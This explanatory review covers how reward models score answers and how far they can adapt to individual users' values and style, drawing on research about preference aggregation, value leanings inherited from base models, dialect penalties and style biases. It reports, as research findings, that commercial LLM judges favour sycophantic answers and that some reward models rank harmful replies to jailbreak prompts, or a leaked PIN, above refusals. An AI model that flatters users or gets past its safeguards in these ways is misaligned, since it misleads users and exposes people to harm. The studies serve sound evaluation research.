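# How well reward models adapt to an individual user's values and style

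## What a reward model computes, and why one score cannot fit users who disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model that stands in for human preference by scoring or comparing a language model's answers to a prompt. Developers need one because training a chatbot produces far more answers than people could read and grade. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores to decide which answers the chatbot should learn to give. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

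An ordinary reward model takes in only the prompt and the answer, so an answer gets the same score whoever asked the question. Such a model, trained on everyone's pooled preferences, is called a global reward model. A personalised reward model also takes in information about the user. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the difference matters. Among users who write "I'm struggling with a loss", some would like a reply that affirms their faith and others would like a secular one, but a single score can rank only one of the two replies first.

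We can tell from how developers train a global reward model that it must fail some people, but we need experiments to find out how far a reward model can adapt to one person.

### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, of which an annotator has marked one as better. Researchers call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". To turn these verdicts into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, call it the canonical formulation. For a reward model r, a prompt x and two answers A and B, it reads:

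P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing through by the first term shows that the prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance that an annotator picks A, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own.

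Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each preference pair this amounts to lowering the loss

log[1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

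The usual test of the finished model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. It also shows only which answer is better, and both may be far from what the user wanted. For that reason, *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that rewrite text, instead measures the distance between the requested text and the delivered text on several scales at once.

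Reward models come in three kinds. A scalar reward model is a language model fine-tuned, usually with the loss above, to output one number for each answer. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that an ordinary chatbot can do this without further training if prompted to act as a judge. A generative model can rate answers one by one or pick the best of several. Malik and colleagues tested each generative model both ways and reported the better result.

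An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. DPO trains the answering model directly on preference pairs, with the same loss, and needs no separate reward model. It defines the score of an answer y to a prompt x as β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer after and before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely. Anyone who has both versions of the model can compute this score and use it to rank answers. *RewardBench* (2024), an early test collection for reward models, ranked implicit models alongside fine-tuned classifiers.

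A generative reward model can take a plain-language description of the user as part of its instructions. A scalar model can also take this description as input, but if its training data contained no such descriptions, only a test will show whether adding one shifts the score toward the user's preferences.

### How the score reaches the user

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N, which leaves the policy (the language model that writes the answers) unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven test suites, then used each of 113 reward models to select among them.

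Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the policy tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly.

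Both uses turn small score differences into large effects. Best-of-N gives the user the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. In reinforcement learning, the best attainable policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(score gap/β). Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their PPO runs, so a score gap of 0.41 would turn even odds into about 3,600 to 1. Real training runs move the policy toward this optimum but stop well short of it.

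### Steering, and what there is to steer

In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the personalised score as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The aim is a policy for each user that earns the highest average score under that user's r. In practice, u has to be something a model can process: a preference stated in the request, a written user profile, a record of past conversations, or parameters that developers fit to the user's earlier choices. Steering a reward model means using this information to change which answer it ranks first.

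It also matters whether the information is about a user's values or style. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates values, which it describes as moral and cultural beliefs, from style, which covers traits of communication such as tone and length. Its two value dimensions come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational, and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Its style dimensions are verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

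One reply to their example prompt, "Do you consider family important?", can put family first, as the user does, but in a cold and long-winded way the user dislikes. Another can be warm and brief but take the opposite stance. The user's choice between these replies shows whether stance or style mattered more to them. Stance and style are not always easy to separate. A hedged answer to a moral question has low confidence as a matter of style, but someone with firm convictions may see the hedging as a stance.

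### One score and two groups of users

Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B to A, that each user is perfectly consistent, and that the training data do not record who made which choice. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss is then

0.6 · log(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.4 · log(1 + exp(d))

and it is lowest where the predicted probability of A equals 0.6, which means d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More data would bring the fit closer to this number and no further. As a description of the population the result is exact. As a guide to individuals it is right for every member of the majority and wrong for every member of the minority, so pairwise accuracy on this pair is 60%, and no other score could do better. Reversing the order would give 40%.

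The average does not show that accuracy on this pair is 100% for users in the majority and 0% for users in the minority. With Best-of-N, the minority's preferred answer is never selected when both answers are among the candidates. The gap of 0.41 also does not show whether users disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. A population in which everyone picks A six times in ten would produce the same data and the same gap. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to current preference training for this reason, arguing that it treats informative variation between people as noise.

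The limit holds for any model that has no information about the user, whatever its size or training method. If a share p of users prefers the first answer of a pair, the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the ceiling for a whole test is the average of these values. If users agree completely on 70% of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, the ceiling is 88%, so a global reward model can still score well. If they split evenly on every pair, the ceiling is 50%.

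Information about the user raises the ceiling on accuracy only to the extent that it distinguishes users who disagree. Suppose half the users in the example are religious and half are secular, and that 90% of the religious users and 30% of the secular users prefer A. Overall, 60% still prefer A, but a model that knows a user's group can reach 80% accuracy by ranking A first for religious users and B first for secular users. Even full knowledge of a user would not raise the ceiling to 100%, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

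### Pooling as a voting rule

With more than two answers, pooling can do worse than the ceiling. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that it wins against another answer, averaged over all the available answers.

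The example now has a third answer, C, and 60% of users rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare each pair equally often. The table gives the share of users who prefer the answer in the row to the answer in the column, the Borda count (here the average of an answer's shares against its two rivals), and the scores that minimise the loss when A's score is set to zero.

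| | against A | against B | against C | Borda count | fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The reward model now ranks B first. Its scores imply that 58% of users prefer B to A, although nobody's view of A and B has changed since the two-answer example and 60% still prefer A. Adding C causes this reversal. Everyone prefers B to C, while 40% prefer C to A, and the formula has to fit all of these results with one number per answer. Accuracy on the pair of A and B drops to 40%, below the 60% that a model could reach without knowing anything about the user.

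Voting theorists call an option that beats every rival head to head, as A does, a Condorcet winner. The Borda count can pass over such an option, a known weakness that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the faults that common RLHF objectives inherit. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible answers to a prompt form a vast space, and the policy that generates them changes while developers collect the data. The Borda result is therefore best read as a tendency of pooled fits, and a particular reward model may rank some pairs differently.

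Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information is decisive for the few who need the grant. If 80% of users lose one point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons go against the information and the reward model learns to leave it out. A better algorithm cannot solve this in general, because the same paper proves that comparisons with hidden context do not always contain enough information to recover the ranking by average benefit. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average benefit when the variation between people is of the same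 kind and size for every answer, which is not the case here.

The three researchers tested this on real data, using a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the pairs, without indicating which criterion applied to each pair. They then counted how often each model gave the higher score to a harmful reply to a "jailbreak", a prompt written to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The rate was 3.7% for the harmlessness model, 52.4% for the helpfulness model and 25.1% for the pooled model. The pooled model was also slightly worse at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model, at 68.2% against 72.6%. The hidden context in this test is the instruction given to annotators, so applying the result to differences between people is an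 analogy, though the mathematics is the same.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Its results reflected the conflict. In one version, the visible text could explain a 0.89 and 0.77 share of the variation on the separate halves, but only 0.53 on the whole. Such a model can show that people are likely to disagree about an answer, but not which side the current user is on.

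### How much real users disagree

How much this matters depends on how much people differ in the answers they want. Researchers most often check this with PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, with samples meant to mirror the census in Britain and the United States. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and the behaviour they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held up to six conversations on topics they chose, two on anything, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating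 to a profile of the person who gave it.

In the survey, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread across the whole scale. Kirk and colleagues also grouped near-identical opening messages from different people and found that their preferences differed even on the same question. One such question was "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. The models' rankings also varied between groups of participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans.

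No model was the favourite of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular one had a 45% chance of getting the highest rating when it appeared among the four. Disagreement between users explains only part of this result, because participants wrote their own prompts and a model can lose by answering one of them badly. The sample also leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it wrote in English. What people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply, so what someone says they want may be a poor guide to the replies they choose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models on offer or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

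Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a more controlled survey. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60 and chose among four replies to each: two written towards opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced, and one default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most people's average choices were near the balanced middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. Twenty-one language models answered the same prompts in English and gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive replies, a combination that covers 41% of the human preferences.

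This uniformity affects reward models because developers usually build preference pairs by drawing several answers from such models. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers drawn this way contained no traditional reply, or no survival-oriented one, so an annotator who wanted one could not choose it. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the PRISM data as if annotators held a particular value, but models trained on the result changed little. When they instead had a single model write four responses "that represent diverse values", the trained models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so these results are evidence of what training can pick up from the data, but not of whether people would have liked the outcome.

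The Community Alignment dataset uses the same method of generating answers and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the dataset is in languages other than English. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which provides far more data for learning one person's taste. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt. With ten or more annotators, a researcher can directly estimate how people split on each pair, and from that the highest accuracy possible for any model that does not know the user.

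### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Personalisation is only one response to such splits. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism, the capacity of an AI system to represent diverse human values. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question, and is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public regards as acceptable. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population would. A steerably pluralistic model gives an answer that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute, such as a value or a school of thought. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the attribute is the individual user's values.

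With the 60 to 40 split, an Overton-pluralistic system would present A and B together. A distributional system would give A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest. This matches the population's preferences, but only 52% of users would get the answer they prefer, fewer than if everyone got A. Such a system is useful for simulating an opinion survey but poorly suited to advising a particular person. Only the steerable system could in principle give every user the answer they prefer. However, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to decide which attributes are acceptable to steer towards, and that broadly defined attributes risk stereotyping the people they represent.

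### What general benchmarks leave unmeasured

Developers choose reward models largely by their results on general benchmarks. Each prompt in RewardBench has one chosen and one rejected answer. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of its labels come from cases with a clear verdict, such as correct code against code with a bug. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In the first five domains, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in the 2025 RewardBench 2 paper averaged 84.1% across the six domains.

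Malik and colleagues deliberately kept user disagreement out of RewardBench 2. They wanted the benchmark to predict how useful a reward model will be for general skills, and they considered preference-based labels too subjective for that. In the safety domain, they took extra care with cases where users might differ about what a model should do. By their own standard, the choice worked for Best-of-N selection, where benchmark scores correlated with results at 0.87. The scores predicted PPO results much less well, and good reward models often failed when they were trained from a different base model than the policy.

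When each item has one right answer, a model that ignores the user can reach 100% accuracy. A global reward model can therefore rank first, and a personalised one gets no credit for its ability to adapt to the user. In the ties domain, where questions such as "name a colour of the rainbow" have many equally good answers, a model even loses points if its scores for the correct answers are too far apart. This penalty is sound when the user is unknown, but a wide gap is desirable when the user has made clear which of several valid answers suits them.

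A test of personalisation needs items where the prompt and both answers stay the same but the correct choice depends on the user. Ghate and colleagues built their test this way and balanced it so that a reward model with no information about the user should score about 50%.

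## The value and style leanings reward models have before any steering

Even without information about the user, a reward model has to rank one of two answers above the other. The balanced test by Ghate and colleagues would not reveal a lean, since a model that always ranked the secular answer first would still score 50%. But the lean matters for steering because it affects how far the scores have to move. Suppose a reward model scores a reply that praises independence one point below a reply that praises family. The model needs no steering for a user who prefers the reply about family. If the user prefers the one about independence, information about the user has to shift the gap by more than one point, so a shift of 0.8 would not change the ranking.

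Ghate and colleagues used survey-based profiles and found that reward models lean towards secular and wordy answers. Other researchers have measured leanings without giving the model any information about a user. Some have tried to trace the leanings to either the base model, which is the language model that developers fine-tune into a reward model, or the preference data they fine-tune it on. Developers can add preference pairs to correct a fault in the data, but few can afford to pretrain a new base model.

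### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Google's Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Meta's Llama 3 models about 128,000. These vocabularies are small enough to test every token, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does so for ten openly available reward models.

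The method, exhaustive token search, starts from a value-laden prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers try each token in the vocabulary as the complete answer, record the reward model's score, and sort the tokens by score. This finds the model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers without anyone having to pick test answers in advance or sample them from a chatbot. A drawback is that the list also contains emoji, blank space and fragments of computer code.

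One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the awareness that strangers have inner lives too. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" high. The lowest scores went to slurs and words for violent crimes in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to broken code in the Llama-based model. Both also ranked words for minority groups near the bottom.

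A low rank for a group's name proves little by itself, since the name would be an odd answer to the question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website whose visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 topics. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers suspect that the models' low ranking is a side effect of harmlessness training, because rejected answers often name such groups, but they did not test this.

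The reward models' rankings resemble each other more than they resemble the visitors' ranking. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Leaving ties aside, two reward models order about 78% of pairs the same way, and a reward model and the visitors about 65%. For example, the visitors put "Universe" first, while five of the ten models put "Unconditional love" first. The visitors are not a representative sample of any group, so their agreement with the models is only a loose indication of how well the models match people in general.

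Reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones, and in several models this remained true after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. This suggests that the preference comes from the base models, since annotators do not reward a word for being common, while pretraining teaches a model which words are likely to come next.

The researchers then asked which shared traits make two reward models rank tokens alike. On its own, a shared base model explained 27% of the variance in how far the models' rankings differed. But when the regression also included the developer, the number of parameters and the position on the RewardBench leaderboard, closeness on the leaderboard was by far the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for the base model. Base model and leaderboard position overlap heavily among the ten models, which were chosen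 from a leaderboard, so this sample cannot show how much of the similarity the base model causes. The three largest Gemma-based models held ranks 2, 3 and 5, and the six Llama-based models all fell between 10 and 20.

### From single words to values

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, quantified the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using two dictionaries in which psychologists have sorted words by the concerns they express. The "Big Two" dictionary covers agency, or pursuing individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, or forming and keeping relationships ("love", "friends", "relationships"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2 covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each reward model and prompt, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

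The study tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The 54 prompts are differently worded questions, half about the best thing there is and half about the worst.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts the pattern reversed, and the Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher as "the worst thing". This reversal rules out the explanation that one family gives higher scores to a certain set of words whatever the question.

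The effect size was between 0.40 and 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher group beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, against 50% with no difference. The difference is moderate, and it is relative, because both families favor communion words over agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, and "love" scores high in both. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words in that top ten, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

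The results for the moral foundations were less consistent. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care showed the expected reversal on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both sets of prompts, which looks more like a difference in how the models handle those words than in their values.

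### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherit the split, it should already be present in the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the Big Two dictionary as the next word after each prompt. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern again reversed on the negative prompts. This held for both the pretrained versions and the versions tuned to follow instructions.

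The researchers also compared the two models over the whole shared vocabulary. To do this, they extended the implicit reward from DPO to pairs of unrelated models. If Gemma assigns probability p to a token and Llama assigns it probability q, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is, up to constants, log q − log p.

In practice this quantity is nearly useless, because most tokens have a tiny probability in both models and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. The remedy is to weight the difference by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

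MWLR = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The following probabilities are invented to show the effect.

| Token | p (Gemma) | q (Llama) | log q − log p | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| a stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The piece of code would be the most characteristic difference between the models by the plain log-ratio, although neither model would ever write it. The weighting reduces its score to almost zero. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each value, which reverses the ranking of tokens.

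To check that the MWLR finds real differences, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original model. The MWLR ranked those ten words highest. A few alternative measures did as well, and one of them, which weights by q alone, also matched the MWLR when the test prompts had a different format from the training prompts. The researchers chose the MWLR because, unlike that alternative, it treats the two models symmetrically.

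"Freedom" scored highest on the measure, at 0.50, when it was applied to the unaltered models with the "greatest thing ever" prompt. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark for bold text. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

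The list also shows the drawbacks of working with single tokens. "Un", "Cur" and "Har" are among the tokens most typical of Llama, but they are only the beginnings of words. "Friend" is also among them, although friendship belongs to communion.

### Training reward models from different starting points

Published reward models differ in their data and training methods, so comparing them cannot show what causes their leanings. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs and settings for both, with the Bradley-Terry loss and two passes through the data, so any remaining difference had to come from the starting model.

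The first runs used Skywork v0.2, a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search on each saved copy. The gap in agency and communion was widest at the beginning, shrank over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stayed about the same. Changes in individual words also show two models moving towards each other. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose and "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while in the Llama-based model, "marriages" and "families" rose and "accuracy" fell.

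Next they trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap narrowed as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two families close together. More pairs also meant more training steps, from about 1,600 in the smallest run to 13,000 in the largest. Longer training alone probably doesn't explain the narrowing, because the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking long before training ended.

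No single user will supply 100,000 comparisons, so adding one person's choices to the general pool will probably not undo an inherited lean. Fewer comparisons might be enough if they focused on agency and communion, since the 100,000 covered every kind of topic.

Two further results make the 100,000 figure look less like a general threshold. The first comes from a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A reward model built on it leaned even more strongly towards communion than the Gemma-based one. The lean did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown, and the gap with the Llama-based model remained after 106,000 pairs.

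A second result comes from two reward models that Yang and colleagues published in 2024, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. Both were trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs and then on the Skywork data, yet the gap between their leanings was still striking. Unlike the other models, these two were trained with an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may well preserve the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues raise this possibility and say that it needs a targeted experiment. The result shows that a large quantity of data does not guarantee a neutral model, but it does not show what 630,000 pairs would do without the extra term.

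In their own runs, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning might erase more of the base model's leanings with the same data. The researchers varied the source and amount of data but not the fine-tuning method.

### How far one-word answers can be trusted

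People rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model normally scores whole paragraphs, where the stance depends on how words combine, so a preference for "freedom" over "love" as a one-word answer may do little to predict which of two long replies about a family quarrel scores higher.

In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues also began to study longer answers. Trying every combination is impossible, so they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had invented to find jailbreaks. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The highest-scoring short answers again contained "LOVE" and "LIFE", and the lowest-scoring contained code and the word "Jews". But the two- and three-token searches used a single Gemma-based model, so they could not test the contrast with Llama, and the high-scoring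 strings were often ungrammatical.

Model size is a less serious limit than the number of model families. The training runs covered only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, but the published reward models went up to 27 billion and the comparison of base models to 70 billion. Results from two families, with a third as an exploratory addition, are enough to show that the choice of base model can matter. They give little evidence of how much it matters across the many base models now in use, and both Gemma 2 and Llama 3 date from 2024.

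Another limitation of comparing families is that it reveals only the leanings on which base models differ. If every company pretrains on much the same text and all the resulting models share a leaning, the comparison will not detect it. The uniform replies that Zhang and colleagues got from their language models suggest that such shared leanings exist.

Finally, the researchers did not train chatbots with their reward models, so they only infer from the top-ranked words that a leaning in the scores would carry over to a chatbot's answers. This is likely, because reinforcement learning amplifies small score gaps.

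### Whose opinions the scores match

Researchers can use surveys to test for leanings in full sentences. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models two sets of multiple-choice questions that people had already answered. One set, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. The other came from PRISM.

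The reward model scores each answer option, and the formula exp(score) / sum of exp(scores) turns the scores into percentages, which are treated as the share of respondents choosing each option. Elle then measured the distance between these percentages and those of a real group. The result is an alignment value between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM it ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model. The ranking of groups by alignment varied less between reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On OpinionQA, the models best matched Americans from the South and those with less formal education, though the ranking of education groups was much less consistent across models (0.42) than the ranking of income groups (0.91).

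The percentages depend on the scale of the scores as well as their ranking. Four options with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. If all the scores are divided by 100, the ranking is the same, but each option gets about 25%. Reward models do differ this much in scale. Across the ten models in the 2025 study by Christian and colleagues, the variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 to 12. A model with a narrow range of scores will look like a population that is evenly split on everything, and it will best match the groups whose members disagree most among themselves. Some of the differences between models, and perhaps some of the stable order of groups, may come from scale rather than opinions.

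An older study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found a different political pattern. It used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, then scored them with three open reward models. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. This preference was strong on climate change and infrastructure, but on taxation the models favored the right-leaning statements.

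Two of the three, UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, also appear among Elle's seven. Largely the same reward models therefore lean left when they score political statements but come closest to Southerners with little formal education when they score survey answers. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Pew's questions cover much more than party politics and people in the same region can support different parties. But they show that a reward model's "opinions" depend heavily on the form of the test, so one test is not enough to conclude that a reward model has a particular group's values.

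Fulay and colleagues also looked for the cause of the left lean. They trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of facts from which they had removed the little political content. Eleven of the twelve resulting models still leaned left. A simple baseline that used only short word sequences did not reproduce the pattern on three of the four datasets, which suggests that differences in wording are not the main cause. The researchers did not settle on a cause. The 2026 findings on agency and communion make pretraining an obvious candidate, but all twelve models were built on the Pythia family, and neither study compared families on political statements.

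### Whose English gets the higher score

Reward models can also have leanings about the way a user writes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench and translated the prompts and answers from mainstream English, using rules that speakers of the variety had checked. They kept the original labels for which answer was better.

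Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model's top-ranked response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was a refusal, but its top-ranked response to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" gave out a number.

The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in both varieties. On the translated texts, every model scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Some of this gap is to be expected from machine translation, since speakers rated the naturalness of texts from one of the two translation tools at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no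 prompts, which weakens the test. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general penalty for the dialect.

When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on the user. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Always mirroring the user's dialect would therefore be wrong for some users, as would never mirroring it.

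### Length, flattery and other surface features

Style leanings are easier to measure, because a researcher can change an answer's style and keep its content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to show more of the feature, then rewrote the result to undo the change. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that both would carry any traces the rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair.

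They report skew, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the altered answer first, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If both choose the flattering answer half the time but on different questions, miscalibration can be as high as 100%. In the sycophancy test, the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did but disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs.

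The four reward models in the study were all trained on the Skywork data. They ranked the answer formatted as a list first in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists almost as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration was above 50%, so random choice would have agreed with people more often. Three commercial language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. All three are from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

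These comparisons judge models against the majority preference of three annotators. A specialist may want the technical terms that most annotators disliked, and a "miscalibrated" model would suit that user better.

### What comes from the data, and what developers can train away

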